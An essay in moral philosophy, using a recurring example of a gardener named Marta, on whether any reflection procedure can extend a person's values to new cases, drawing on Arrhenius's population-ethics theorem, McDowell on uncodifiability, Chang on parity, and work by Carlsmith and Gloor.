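A reader of Dai's essay recommended asking why one cares about a concept until only one extension remains, and thought that anyone left with several probably had not asked deeply enough. If Marta cares about native species because local insects need them, she has a reason to welcome the orchid. If she likes nature to look after itself, she has a reason to welcome the butterfly. The advice is good, but Marta's reasons may have gone together as regularly as the features did, so that she never had to choose between them.

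Armstrong suggests combining the candidates cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms, so that no plausible value is lost completely. Suppose Marta can divide ten square metres between the butterfly's food plant and the orchid. Every division scores 10 if she adds the areas, but if she adds their natural logarithms, five metres each scores 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22, while nine and one scores 2.20 + 0 = 2.20. Adding logarithms also rules out giving everything to one species, because the logarithm falls without limit as an area approaches zero. Armstrong calls this method a placeholder for a full one. It fails if the candidates are directly opposed, for example if one values suffering and another condemns it.

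Filan doubted that the list of candidates could be kept manageable. The public ledger behind Bitcoin gets longer almost every day, so the world keeps entering states it has never been in before. A rule that a person wants a high bank balance until the ledger reaches a length it hasn't yet reached, and a low one afterwards, fits all the person's past behaviour. Armstrong answered that we should ignore such sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them. Human values don't generally reverse for no reason, and most people would say they don't want theirs to. This is a reasonable answer to Filan's example, although Armstrong didn't fully work out how to program it. It doesn't help Marta much, because none of her four rules is strange enough to dismiss.

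### Agreement that ends at the extremes

Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, argues that the large moral theories, which people have refined for centuries, give guidance that diverges most where the stakes are highest.

He starts by observing that people with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness diverge in a similar way. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come top, but when they ask about positive emotions, Latin American countries do. Children learn the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't show whether happiness consists of satisfaction with life or of positive emotion. Two people who learned from the same cases may therefore disagree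 about whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier, even if they have agreed about everyone they discussed before.

Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who emphasise moral rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But he suggests that a utilitarian who took the theory far enough would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. He admits that the comparison with strength fails here, because a person with a very strong grip at least has fairly strong arms, whereas the believer would find the utilitarian's ideal world abominable.

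His second comparison is with the trains around San Francisco. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch can take any of them. After West Oakland, the lines run to opposite sides of the map. Alexander says his own morality amounts to following all the lines at once. This works on the shared track, but beyond it every destination seems repugnant because it is far from where some of the other lines go.

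This differs from a disagreement between Marta and her brother, because one person can have the conflict alone and more self-knowledge may not remove it. Alexander says it is a problem only for subjectivists like himself, because a realist can do whatever is actually right. That seems too generous to realism, because a realist still has to work out which line is right, and the everyday judgements that serve as evidence all come from the stretch the lines share.

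Some of Alexander's readers cautiously proposed sticking to actions that several theories approve of. Another reader agreed that this suits almost everyone, since almost nobody could carry out the extreme plans, but noted that a being with the power to reshape the world would have to choose.

### Carrying values through a change of picture

The most encouraging reply is that people have already carried their values through many changes in how they see the world. They kept eating food after learning that it is made of atoms, and they extended moral ideas far beyond the cases their ancestors had in mind. Armstrong told AXRP that his favourite example is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He sees the second as a fairly direct extension of the first, although it contradicts much of what the declaration's original authors intended. He accepts that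 such extensions can fail, but thinks the ones we know of have tended not to be disastrous.

These examples show that people can find a way to go on after a concept breaks down, and often come to agree on it, but not that their earlier values determined the result. Armstrong describes legal equality as a distillation of many conflicting feelings about fairness, which kept some and left others out. He says that if people began again with the same feelings, they might arrive at a different idea of equality.

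In an online discussion, Armstrong made a similar point about contraception. Earlier generations wanted to have children and to enjoy sex, and could not easily pursue one without the other. After contraception separated them, many people concluded that enjoying sex had been worthwhile for its own sake all along. But people surveyed beforehand would probably have given mixed answers, and some people still disagree strongly. Armstrong thinks people partly preserved their values and partly adjusted them, then described whatever they had kept as their true values.

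This weakens the historical evidence, because the people who judge whether an extension succeeded already hold the extended values. Most people who support votes for women today grew up with the idea. They may well be right, but a very different extension could also have produced people who approved of it.

Past success also depended on which cases came up. Armstrong observes that people have extended human rights fairly easily because the line between humans and other animals is relatively clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, with minds unlike ours and perhaps no interest in some of the things we value most, people would have had to decide long ago whether "human" included them.

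## Can any procedure cover every new case?

A procedure that covers every new case is easy to find. Marta could refuse every proposal she has not seen before, or toss a coin whenever she is unsure. The table shows how three such rules would apply to the butterfly that moved north by itself.

| Rule | What Marta does about the butterfly | Why the rule is not satisfying |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | She removes its food plants | The answer has nothing to do with what she cares about |
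| Toss a coin | She keeps or removes the plants, depending on the coin | The choice is arbitrary |
| Follow your first impression | She keeps the plants if she likes the look of the butterfly | She can never be mistaken |

A single principle, such as "always do whatever produces the most pleasure", is a more serious candidate. Someone who could predict all the consequences could apply it to the butterfly, the nursery and the mosquito nets. It might satisfy someone who cared only about pleasure, at least until they met something only a little like pleasure, as Carlsmith does among the mirror-like machines. But Marta also cares about her brother, her promises and wild nature, so the principle would cover her cases only by ignoring most of her values.

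The difficult question is therefore whether a *satisfying* procedure can cover every case. Such a procedure would have to give definite answers without arbitrary choices, stay connected to what the person cares about, allow for mistakes, and finish.

### An argument that none can

Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that any procedure can do all this. The argument below combines their reasons, but none of them states it in this form.

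1. A reflection procedure works from the person's present judgements, standards and concepts, together with the facts.
2. In a rich world, some cases that matter allow several incompatible extensions of these judgements, standards and concepts.
3. Neither the facts nor the person's standards rank these extensions.
4. Where a case matters, a satisfying procedure may neither choose arbitrarily nor stay silent.

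Therefore, no procedure is satisfying for all cases.

An extension here is a way of applying the person's values to a new case, which may involve giving some of them up. A case matters if people who accept one extension would consider the verdict of another a serious mistake.

Suppose Marta's cellar floods every winter, and a drain can only go through the nest of the ant colony that can suffer as a whole. Biologists tell her that digging will cut the colony in half and that both halves will live on as healthy colonies. She has always thought it cruel to inflict a terrible injury on an animal for convenience. She has also judged injuries by how the animal fares afterwards. These two standards agreed about every animal she knew, because an animal such as a dog would die if cut in half. In this case, digging is cruel by the first standard but does no lasting harm by the second.

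If nothing ranks the two extensions, a procedure can pick one anyway, give no answer, or run forever, and none of these is satisfying. But this conclusion applies only to procedures that start from Marta's present outlook. A beekeeper who divides hives every spring may already have a settled view about dividing colonies.

### Intuitions from a smaller world

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a background in philosophy, offers support for the claim that our values can be extended in several ways. He treats an ethical theory as a procedure that takes a moral claim and endorses it, rejects it or does neither. His thesis of moral indefinability is that no ethical theory both answers every moral dilemma acceptably and has the virtues we want in a theory, such as precision and simplicity.

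Ngo's main reason is that moral intuitions evolved to help people live together in small groups. Many pressures shaped them, and none favoured consistent answers to questions about billions of lives. We should therefore not expect principles based on these intuitions to work well at that scale.

For example, Marta thinks her niece does nothing wrong by deciding not to have children, because a child who is never born loses nothing. She also thinks it would be terrible if humanity died out, even if this happened because everyone made the same decision. But the same reason would apply to everyone's decision, so she needs another reason to regret extinction. She could say that music and friendship would disappear. Then she has to decide how great a threat to them would justify pressuring people to have children, and her everyday judgements give her little help with that.

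Ngo expects theories that respect both kinds of intuition to fail in one of several ways. A theory might give no verdict on an important choice. It might endorse a vague claim but reject every way of making it precise. Or it might switch to different principles when the number of lives at stake passes some threshold, with no good reason for that threshold.

Given the evolutionary argument, we can't assume that our moral intuitions extend neatly to new cases, but they still might. Our ancestors didn't need to multiply seven-digit numbers either, yet the rules they could have learned from counting small groups of things determine the answers. To show that moral intuitions are different, we need a case in which they are demonstrably inconsistent with one another.

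### Five conditions that conflict

Population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, provides such a case. A population axiology orders possible populations by how good they are. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves that no population axiology meets all of the five conditions below. "Welfare" means how good a life is for the person who lives it, and each comparison assumes that other things are equal.

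- **Egalitarian Dominance.** Suppose two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare. If that level is higher than anyone's in the second, the first population is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight gain for one person does not outweigh very large gains for enough other people. For some number *n*, it is at least as good for *n* people to have excellent lives as for those *n* to have lives barely worth living and one further person to be slightly better off.
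- **Non-Elitism.** It is at least as good for everyone to be slightly below the top level as for one person to be at the top and enough others to be far below.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding them.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** For any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

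Most people would probably accept each condition on its own, but familiar theories violate at least one. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, violates Weak Quality Addition. A thousand excellent lives at 100 add up to 100,000. A thousand terrible lives at −100 and 200,001 lives at 1 add up to 100,001, so total utilitarianism ranks the second group higher.

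If we instead rank populations by average welfare, we violate Weak Non-Sadism. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 82, while adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it to 10. Adding the person in misery therefore ranks above adding a hundred people whose lives are worth living.

Arrhenius's proof combines many small steps. By applying Non-Elitism repeatedly, he shows that even a large group at the top may have to lose a lot of welfare if this raises enough people from the bottom. Together with similar steps from the other conditions, this leads to a contradiction. He does not assume that every two populations are comparable, so a theory can't avoid the contradiction just by leaving some pairs unranked. If one of the conditions ranks a pair and the theory doesn't, the theory violates that condition.

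Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs of a series of these results and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth, the one Arrhenius favours. Other critics question the results' assumption that a finite number of slight decreases leads from a very good life to a very bad one. Perhaps no number of small pleasures makes up for losing all one's friends, in which case some decrease along the way is not slight. A theory could then avoid the contradiction, but it would have to specify where that decrease occurs.

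The theorem shows that someone who accepts all five conditions must give up at least one when extending their values, though they can choose which. It is weaker evidence that there is no basis for ranking the choices, because people may hold some conditions more firmly than others. Someone who was never sure about Non-Elitism can drop it without much regret. The conflict also arises without new concepts or new kinds of being, since only the number of lives in the populations is unfamiliar.

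### What a code leaves out

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules, however flexible, could capture a reasonably adult moral outlook. For example, a kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sparing one person's feelings is sometimes wrong because someone else's right is more important. To be reliably kind, a person must therefore recognise when fairness matters more. The same is true of every other virtue, because any of them may be relevant in the same situation.

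McDowell thinks that however carefully we wrote all this down as rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck us as wrong, even though we had not changed our minds. Philosophers call this claim uncodifiability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes a related view to Richard Holton, that each moral truth has a principle that explains it but no finite set of principles explains them all.

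McDowell draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the rule the teacher had in mind and the one he seems to be following. If the teacher explains the rule in other words, the pupil may interpret those differently too.

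McDowell thinks we are still right to be confident about what comes after 1,000, but not because a mechanism in our minds guarantees every future step. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says people usually go on in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense "of what is similar to what else".

In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, McDowell (1984) compares a common picture of understanding to a contract, in which learning a word obliges someone to use it in certain ways from then on. If "cruel" worked like this, Marta would already be committed to a verdict on dividing the ant colony. But if people agree on how to go on because they react alike, they may disagree where their reactions differ. Marta and her brother may disagree about the ants, even though nearly everyone continues the number series in the same way.

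McDowell would not accept the reconstructed argument as it stands. He holds that a person can see correctly what a situation requires even if no formula captures what they see. On his view, when people disagree about a hard case and have run out of arguments, and say things like "don't you see?", there can still be a right answer even if no formula would settle the matter. If he is right, a choice that nobody can derive from a standard need not be arbitrary.

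This objection is serious, and it is most convincing when we have some reason to trust the person's judgement. An experienced nurse has seen how hundreds of patients responded to the way she treated them. Nobody has comparable experience with divided ant colonies, so if Marta sees cruelty and her brother sees ordinary gardening, it is hard to know which of them to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Uri Leibowitz's view that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in completely new circumstances.

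Uncodifiability is also a greater problem for procedures that have to end with something like a code. Christiano's simulated person has to produce a utility function, and Gloor's has to give a precise specification of values. A person who uses reflective equilibrium can instead keep consulting her own judgement as new cases arise.

### Can a procedure acquire new standards?

The argument assumes that a procedure has only the standards it started with, but people acquire new standards as they learn. McDowell observes that pupils who have seen and discussed a few examples can go on to new ones by themselves, because teaching can change and enrich the similarities they notice. A year of study might likewise teach Marta what matters in the life of a colony.

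Whether this answers the argument depends on where the new standard comes from. If it follows from her old standards and the facts, then those already ranked the extensions, and the case was not really open. If it does not, something else must have produced it, such as the people she spent time with. Vets who treat wounds might teach her to attend to the injury, while beekeepers might teach her to attend to how the colonies do afterwards. We would then need a reason to treat one group's teaching as more authoritative than the other's.

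We could revise the argument so that a procedure's starting point includes the teachers and experiences it provides. The argument would then apply to the choice between vets and beekeepers. But it would fail wherever every reasonable way of learning led Marta to the same view, and this may happen often. The objection therefore reduces the number of open cases, perhaps by a lot, but does not guarantee that none remain.

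### How many open cases will anyone meet?

Nobody meets every possible case. If Marta makes 50 choices a day for 60 years, she makes 50 × 365 × 60 = 1,095,000 choices, nearly all of them about everyday matters such as what to have for breakfast, how to deal with slugs or whether to ring her brother. A list of the right answers would be long but finite.

Having a finite number of cases does not by itself help much. Marta's past judgements left open two of her four kinds of plant and animal, and no list could give the right answer for those two unless something made one answer right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that philosophers on both sides generally refuse to count enormous lists of situations and verdicts as moral principles, because such lists explain nothing.

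A procedure would be more likely to cover every new case if the considerations that matter were finite. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argue that moral knowledge requires this. They hold that a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and that a finite number of conditions can cancel them or bring them into play in regular ways. For example, that a remark is funny is a reason to make it, unless it is offensive. They think that someone with practical wisdom, who can judge reliably in a full range of new circumstances, must have at least an implicit grasp of exceptionless principles. Critics reply that this assumes too much about how far anyone's wisdom extends. If nobody judges reliably in every new circumstance, we don't need exceptionless principles to explain such an ability.

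How much open cases matter in practice depends on how often they come up. Suppose one choice in a million is open, independently of the others. Marta has about a two-in-three chance of meeting at least one in her life. If the rate is one in a billion, her chance is about one in a thousand. These rates are invented, and they would presumably be higher for someone who makes decisions about new technology or about millions of people.

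The argument's conclusion follows from even one open case, so the fact that most cases are ordinary does not refute it. But a procedure that fails to cover every possible case could still serve most people well for a lifetime.

### Answers that take too long to find

Even when a person's standards settle a case, working out the answer may take too long. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) applies this theory to ethics, for both human minds and machines.

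Suppose Marta checks every combination of her judgements to find the largest set that fits together. With 30 judgements, she has 2^30, or about a billion, combinations. A computer that checks a billion per second would finish in about a second. With 60 judgements it would need more than 36 years, and with 100 about 40 trillion years. Much faster methods exist for many problems of this kind, but the general problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that avoids such rapid growth in running time for every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. For some of these problems, even a good approximation is NP-hard to find.

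Some questions have no general method of solution. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose Marta ought to switch off any program that would one day do harm. No method can identify all such programs in advance. Turing's proof covers every possible program and assumes machines with unlimited memory, so people may still be able to check a small program on an actual computer.

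These examples have answers that people may be unable to find, whereas the reconstructed argument concerns cases that may have no answer. On the constitutive view, a result that nobody can compute might still define what is valuable, just as Christiano's simulation defines a goal without being run. Complexity is a more serious problem for anyone who needs to use a procedure to decide what to do.

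### If the facts do rank the extensions

Realists can hold that something does rank the extensions. If truths about value don't depend on Marta's attitudes, one way of treating the colony may be right even if she has no idea which. A satisfying procedure would then have to find the right one.

Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, doubts that reflection could do so. He argues against non-naturalist realism, which holds that moral facts are not natural facts and do not cause anything. On this view, moral facts cannot have caused our moral beliefs in the way that trees cause our beliefs about trees, and evolution and culture shaped those beliefs instead. Hayward does not conclude that they are all false, since a trait such as altruism may be both useful and good. But it was also useful for our ancestors to favour their relatives in ways that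 we now condemn, so he expects our starting beliefs to mix truth and error.

Philosophers hope that reflection can separate true beliefs from false ones, largely by checking which beliefs fit together. Hayward objects that the true ones might not fit together. Marta may have a special reason to help her brother and an equally real reason to buy the mosquito nets. These reasons favour different choices, but they do not contradict each other. If she gives one up to make her values more coherent, she may be discarding a truth. Hayward sees no reason to assume that the moral truth is simple or systematic, and thinks it could be vague or indeterminate in places.

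A realist might answer that looking for simple theories has worked well in science. Hayward replies that this success is evidence about science and doesn't carry over to ethics. He admits that making our moral views more coherent seems to improve them. But he suggests that they may improve by becoming more useful or easier to accept, and that people who value this kind of improvement should give up non-naturalism. He leaves open whether his arguments also apply to realists who think moral facts are natural facts.

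Realism is therefore only a partial answer to the argument. It allows every case to have a right answer, but does not guarantee that every case has one or that reflection will find it. If the truth about the ant colony is indeterminate, a perfect procedure would show that it is, and this should not count as a failure.

### Do moral words follow a pattern?

Even without realism, people's standards might settle more than they realise. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) start from how ordinary facts change moral judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. When we learn that breaking it saved a life, we think the act was right, and when we learn that many more people died as a result, we think it was wrong after all.

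Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains why Jackson, Pettit and Smith think there is a hidden pattern in how people use words like "right" and "wrong". People learn these words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this would be inexplicable if the examples had nothing in common. The pattern may be very complicated, and may be a list of alternatives. Perhaps every game either has a winner, requires skill or is only for amusement. If "cruel" has a pattern like this, Marta might already know enough to judge the drain without being able to explain how.

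Tsu considers other explanations of this competence. People may learn a word from typical examples rather than from a feature that all examples share. This would explain why they recognise robins as birds more quickly than they do penguins. They may also rely on generalisations that have exceptions, such as that birds fly. Or, as McDowell suggests, they may need to share a way of life. In Tsu's example, a Chinese observer sees filial piety when an elderly man in colourful clothes dances in front of his aged parents. Someone from elsewhere could watch many such dances, notice what they have in common and still not understand why they are pious.

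Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply because of how things are, so it would be incredible if the acts we call wrong shared no pattern. Tsu replies that people consistently use the word "jade" for two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions. He claims only that the case for a hidden pattern is not compelling, which seems right.

But even if there is a pattern, it may not settle every case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that a competent speaker may sometimes judge it indeterminate whether something is a game. Several patterns can also fit everything people have agreed on so far, as with Marta's rules about native species. Still, an unusual case is not necessarily an open one. People take longer to classify the penguin, but they do get it right.

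### Must a procedure always answer?

The easiest premise to give up is that a satisfying procedure must not choose arbitrarily or stay silent when a case matters. Marta could adopt a rule in advance that she may choose either option whenever her standards don't settle a case. This rule covers every case, and she might accept it after careful thought.

But other rules would cover every case too. "If nothing settles it, avoid whatever might be cruel" would stop Marta from digging the drain, while the permissive rule would let her dig. Neither rule is neutral, since the permissive one may allow serious cruelty and the cautious one may leave the cellar flooded for no good reason. The cautious rule also wouldn't help if the flood were harming a neighbour with bad lungs, because then either choice might be cruel. Marta needs a reason to prefer one rule, and her standards may not give her one.

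She could also accept that some choices are arbitrary. A country has to decide which side of the road people drive on, and either side will do as long as everyone keeps to it. Marta might similarly decide to be someone who doesn't divide colonies, and live by that decision. Carlsmith thinks people have to make some choices of this kind. But although this would give her an answer, reflection would not have shown her what to value, and she would have no reason to think that someone who decided differently had made a mistake.

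It may also be acceptable for a procedure to give no answer in some cases. Ngo suggests that values may be more like tastes than facts. Nobody expects a simple, precise theory of which foods a person enjoys, and people manage well without one. This is reassuring when Marta is choosing between two roses, but less so when she is deciding about the ants, because the cellar will flood whether or not she has an answer.

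Without this premise, some procedures cover every case, but they don't meet all six demands. Given the premise, a limited version of the conclusion still holds. If a person's values depend on their own attitudes, and these attitudes developed in a narrower range of situations than the person might meet, then some possible cases are probably open, and no procedure that starts from those attitudes can settle them without an arbitrary choice. "Probably" is needed because it is hard to rule out that something ranks the ways of extending the attitudes to these cases and nobody has found it yet.

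Realists can accept the weaker conclusion that nobody can be sure in advance that a procedure will find the right answer in every case. Neither conclusion implies that open cases are common or that every agent must face them. A chess player who wanted only to win, and did nothing but play chess, could have a procedure that covered every case.

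## What follows if no procedure is satisfying?

Even if some cases are open, so that no procedure could settle them for Marta without an arbitrary choice, it does not follow that every value is as good as any other. Someone who drinks petrol because they think it is gin is still making a mistake, and Marta still has good reason not to pave her whole garden. Her standards also rule out many options in the open cases. She can't say whether cutting the ant colony in half would be cruel, but destroying it for fun would be cruel on either view of injury.

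Reflection is still useful. Marta, for example, would do well to find out whether plastic turf gets hot. And one procedure can be much better than another even if neither meets all six demands, as with voting methods. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates meets a short list of reasonable conditions, but few people concluded that counting votes is no better than letting an arbitrarily chosen person decide.

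But she can't wait for an idealised self to answer every question. Her cellar is flooding, and she has to decide what to do about it.

### Choosing for oneself

Carlsmith distinguishes passive from active ethics, using the philosopher Ruth Chang's terms. A passive agent tries to conform to a standard that already exists. For a realist, the standard is the truth about value, and for an idealising subjectivist, it is whatever the idealised self would value. An active agent creates part of the standard by choosing.

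Carlsmith uses a circular case to show how a purely passive agent can get stuck. Suppose Marta should do whatever she would do if she had full information. Once she has it and asks what to do about the drain, the answer is still whatever she would do with full information. She now has to predict her own decision, but she is waiting for the prediction before she decides. Carlsmith admits that some versions of idealising subjectivism avoid this circle. If the theory refers to desires, for example, Marta can notice what she wants. But he thinks the same habit of looking elsewhere for a standard produces the endless checks on checks.

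If Carlsmith is right, people would not have to follow their idealised selves, even if those selves were perfectly definite. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

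Carlsmith still consults imaginary versions of himself. One is a ghost that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives as vividly as his own. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He becomes less confident in its advice as he imagines it copying itself, founding a civilisation and growing harder to understand. He treats all these imagined selves as advisers and makes the decisions himself.

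The obvious objection is that a choice without a standard is arbitrary. Carlsmith answers that it differs from picking one of two identical tins of soup, because the chooser is not indifferent. He doesn't claim to explain the difference fully, and this answer is not enough, because Marta may care intensely about her decision not to divide colonies but might have cared just as much about the opposite one. He also says that such a choice is in a sense infallible, which is hard to reconcile with the demand that people can be mistaken about what to value. Marta could still be wrong about the facts, or discover that the decision conflicts with something else she has chosen.

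### Options on a par

Chang (2025), in the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, gives a more detailed account of such choices. She rejects the assumption that if two options are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse, or equally good. She adds a fourth possibility, parity. Two options are on a par if each is better in some respects, they differ greatly in kind, and they are still in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

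Chang's main argument concerns small improvements. Suppose Marta thinks that saving her brother's nursery and buying mosquito nets are both good uses of her 20,000 euros, and that neither is better. If they were equally good, adding 100 nets would make buying nets the better option. But Marta may hear about the extra nets and still be torn, so the options are not equally good. Chang thinks they are not incomparable either, because then no choice between them could be rational, and people choose between such things for good reasons all the time.

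Chang considers two other explanations of hard choices. The first is that the person does not know enough. But she points out that you can taste two teas, know exactly how much you like each at this moment, and still find that neither tastes better and that slightly improving one would not settle which is better. The second is that the comparison is vague. Chang replies that we can settle a vague case by stipulation, for example by deciding that a borderline vehicle counts as a bus. But it would be wrong to settle a child's foster placement by tossing a coin between two definitions of the child's best interests.

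This reply is not decisive, and some philosophers, including John Broome, explain such cases by vagueness. A coin toss may seem wrong in the foster case simply because the child's future is important and the child deserves careful attention. If so, our reaction reflects how seriously we take the decision and doesn't show whether the comparison is vague.

On Chang's view, a rational person whose options are on a par can commit or drift. Committing means putting oneself behind an option, or some feature of it, and this can give the option new value. In her example, someone must choose a partner from Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par. Committing to Harry may make him the best partner for her, and also makes late nights with strangers less attractive. If she drifts into life with Harry instead, she chooses him for good reasons but does not put herself behind the choice. Tom and Dick are then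 still on a par with him, and an invitation from either has a different significance than it would if she had committed.

Marta could likewise commit to her brother. She would then have more reason to help him next year, whereas if she drifted, she would face the same hard choice again. Chang's account applies only to options that are already on a par, so it doesn't make everything a matter of will. For example, Marta couldn't make petrol good to drink by committing to it.

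Within that limit, however, the commitment is still open to the charge of arbitrariness. Chang says there may be reasons to commit to one thing over another, but they cannot guide the commitment. Marta could therefore have committed to the nets just as rationally. Chang considers this freedom central to being a rational agent, because people make themselves who they are by exercising it. Someone who hoped reflection would teach them what matters may be disappointed.

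Parity also fits some open cases better than others. It describes the nursery and the nets well, because Marta knows what is good about each. It fits the ants less well. Digging is much worse than leaving the cellar wet by one of her standards and clearly better by the other, so the options are not close in value by either standard. Marta would have to decide how to apply the word "injury" before she could compare them.

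### When to form convictions

Gloor asks when people should stop exploring and form convictions, and he doubts that waiting is the neutral choice. Before Marta can reflect, she has to decide whether to do it alone, what to read first and whether to alter her own mind. If she is competent to make those decisions, she may also be competent to decide that her brother has a special claim on her, since she has far more experience of having a brother than of simulated lives.

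He does not conclude that everyone should make up their mind early. On the assumption that anti-realism is true, he lists good and bad reasons for each course:

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to later reflection | You have tried to form a view and are still unsure, or you suspect that your present picture of the options is incomplete or confused | Other people's intuitions differ from yours, or you assume without much thought that nothing matters unless realism is true |
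| Forming convictions now | You can't help being convinced and understand rival views well, or a view is too important to you to risk losing it | You think anti-realism makes it impossible to be wrong, or that a rational person must have a precise utility function |

Another bad reason for deferring is the hope that reflection will stop one's choices from feeling a bit arbitrary. Gloor thinks this feeling may never go away for someone who has not practised forming opinions. More time and information would not change what it is like to ask oneself what to value.

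Gloor imagines a critic who asks why anyone would hold a moral conviction while admitting that equally thoughtful people could reject it. He answers by comparing morality to athletic fitness. Marathon runners and sprinters are both fit, but in different ways, and no fact makes one of them the ideal athlete. A runner who understands this can still devote years to the marathon. Similarly, someone may care deeply about one way of doing good and accept that there are others.

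The comparison is weaker where a conviction affects other people, since a marathon runner does not make anyone else run. Gloor replies that people also have to decide how to treat those who disagree with them, and that they can respect other people's convictions much as a voter accepts their party's election loss. This helps with human opponents, but not with beings that can't take part in such an arrangement, such as an ant colony.

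A greater problem is that protecting a conviction also protects any mistake in it. Someone with a cruel prejudice could say that it is too important to expose to argument. Gloor justifies protecting a view by how much it matters to the person, and people can be deeply attached to bad ideas. His advice to understand the rival views first reduces this danger, but he gives it for a different reason.

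### What ten idealised selves agree on

People might also accept that reflection leaves gaps and act on what it does settle. Carlsmith suggests that hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend his resources on eating bricks. He can therefore regard doing so as a mistake even if those versions disagree about almost everything else.

Suppose Marta has to decide what will happen to her garden after her death. It could become a closed nature reserve, a place for children to play, or a car park. She has ten acceptable idealised selves, meaning that nothing is obviously wrong with the way any of them reflected. They rank the options as follows:

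| Selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Reserve | Playground | Car park |
| Four | Playground | Reserve | Car park |

A cautious rule would reject any option if all ten selves prefer the same alternative to it. This excludes the car park, since all ten prefer both the reserve and the playground. The rule permits either of these and does not rank them.

Marta could go further by counting votes, and the reserve would win by six to four. But if she had considered ten selves with more sociable histories, the playground might have won. She could instead add up how strongly each self feels. Suppose each of the six who prefer the reserve gives it 7 out of 10 and the playground 6, while each of the other four gives the reserve 1 and the playground 9. The reserve then scores 6 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 46, and the playground scores 6 × 6 + 4 × 9 = 72. The playground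 now wins, provided that all ten selves use the scale in the same way.

Unless all ten selves favour the same method, neither method has the unanimous support that justified excluding the car park. Marta may do better to look for another option, such as closing the garden while the birds nest and opening it from August, which all ten might prefer to both original plans.

Using unanimity to reject options is safer than requiring it before acting. Suppose all ten selves rank leaving the garden to Marta's niece, with no instructions, just below their first choice. If Marta acts only when every self considers the result at least as good as that, she can choose neither the reserve nor the playground. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe a similar rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed for AI systems. It selects policies that are at least as good as inaction by every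 set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes this test, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it often.

Agreement also becomes rarer as the number of selves grows. If each self had an independent 95% chance of rejecting some plan, all ten would reject it about 60% of the time, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60. With 100 selves, this falls to about 0.6%. Idealised versions of one person are not independent, so they should agree more often, but a single acceptable self who likes car parks would still prevent unanimity. Marta therefore needs a reason for including or excluding that self. If she excludes it because it likes car parks, she learns nothing from the others' agreement.

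The gap between the two remaining options can also cause trouble if Marta chooses more than once. She might set up the reserve, turn it into a playground a year later, and then turn it back into a slightly smaller reserve because the builders kept a strip of land. The rule permits each change, yet all ten selves would have preferred the original reserve to the smaller one. She can avoid this by refusing any option that all of them rank below one she has given up, which makes her permitted options depend partly on her earlier choices.

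The main objection to acting only when the selves agree is that it gives no guidance when they disagree, and those may be the choices that trouble Marta most. It can also fail in new cases, even if the selves don't conflict. Perhaps none of the ten has formed a view about the ant colony, and each might be able to extend its values to that case in several ways.

### Learning new ends

The responses so far treat an open case as a problem for the values a person already has. Some philosophers think people can discover new ends through experience. Elijah Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* (1997) that practical reasoning includes more than finding means to existing ends. On his view, people also generalise from experience about what matters, much as they generalise about the weather. Pleasure and displeasure help them notice that particular things are worthwhile or disappointing.

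Suppose Marta joins a conservation group to protect orchids. After several Saturdays, she realises that the best part is teaching children the names of plants. She had not wanted to teach before, so teaching is not just a new way to get something she already wanted. She concludes that teaching matters and offers to help at the local school.

This account suits a changing world because it doesn't require anyone to list their ends in advance. A creature with fixed ends would do well only in surroundings that suited those ends. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Millgram describes humans as serial hyperspecialisers, who can move from one specialised way of life to another and have to learn the new one's standards when they get there.

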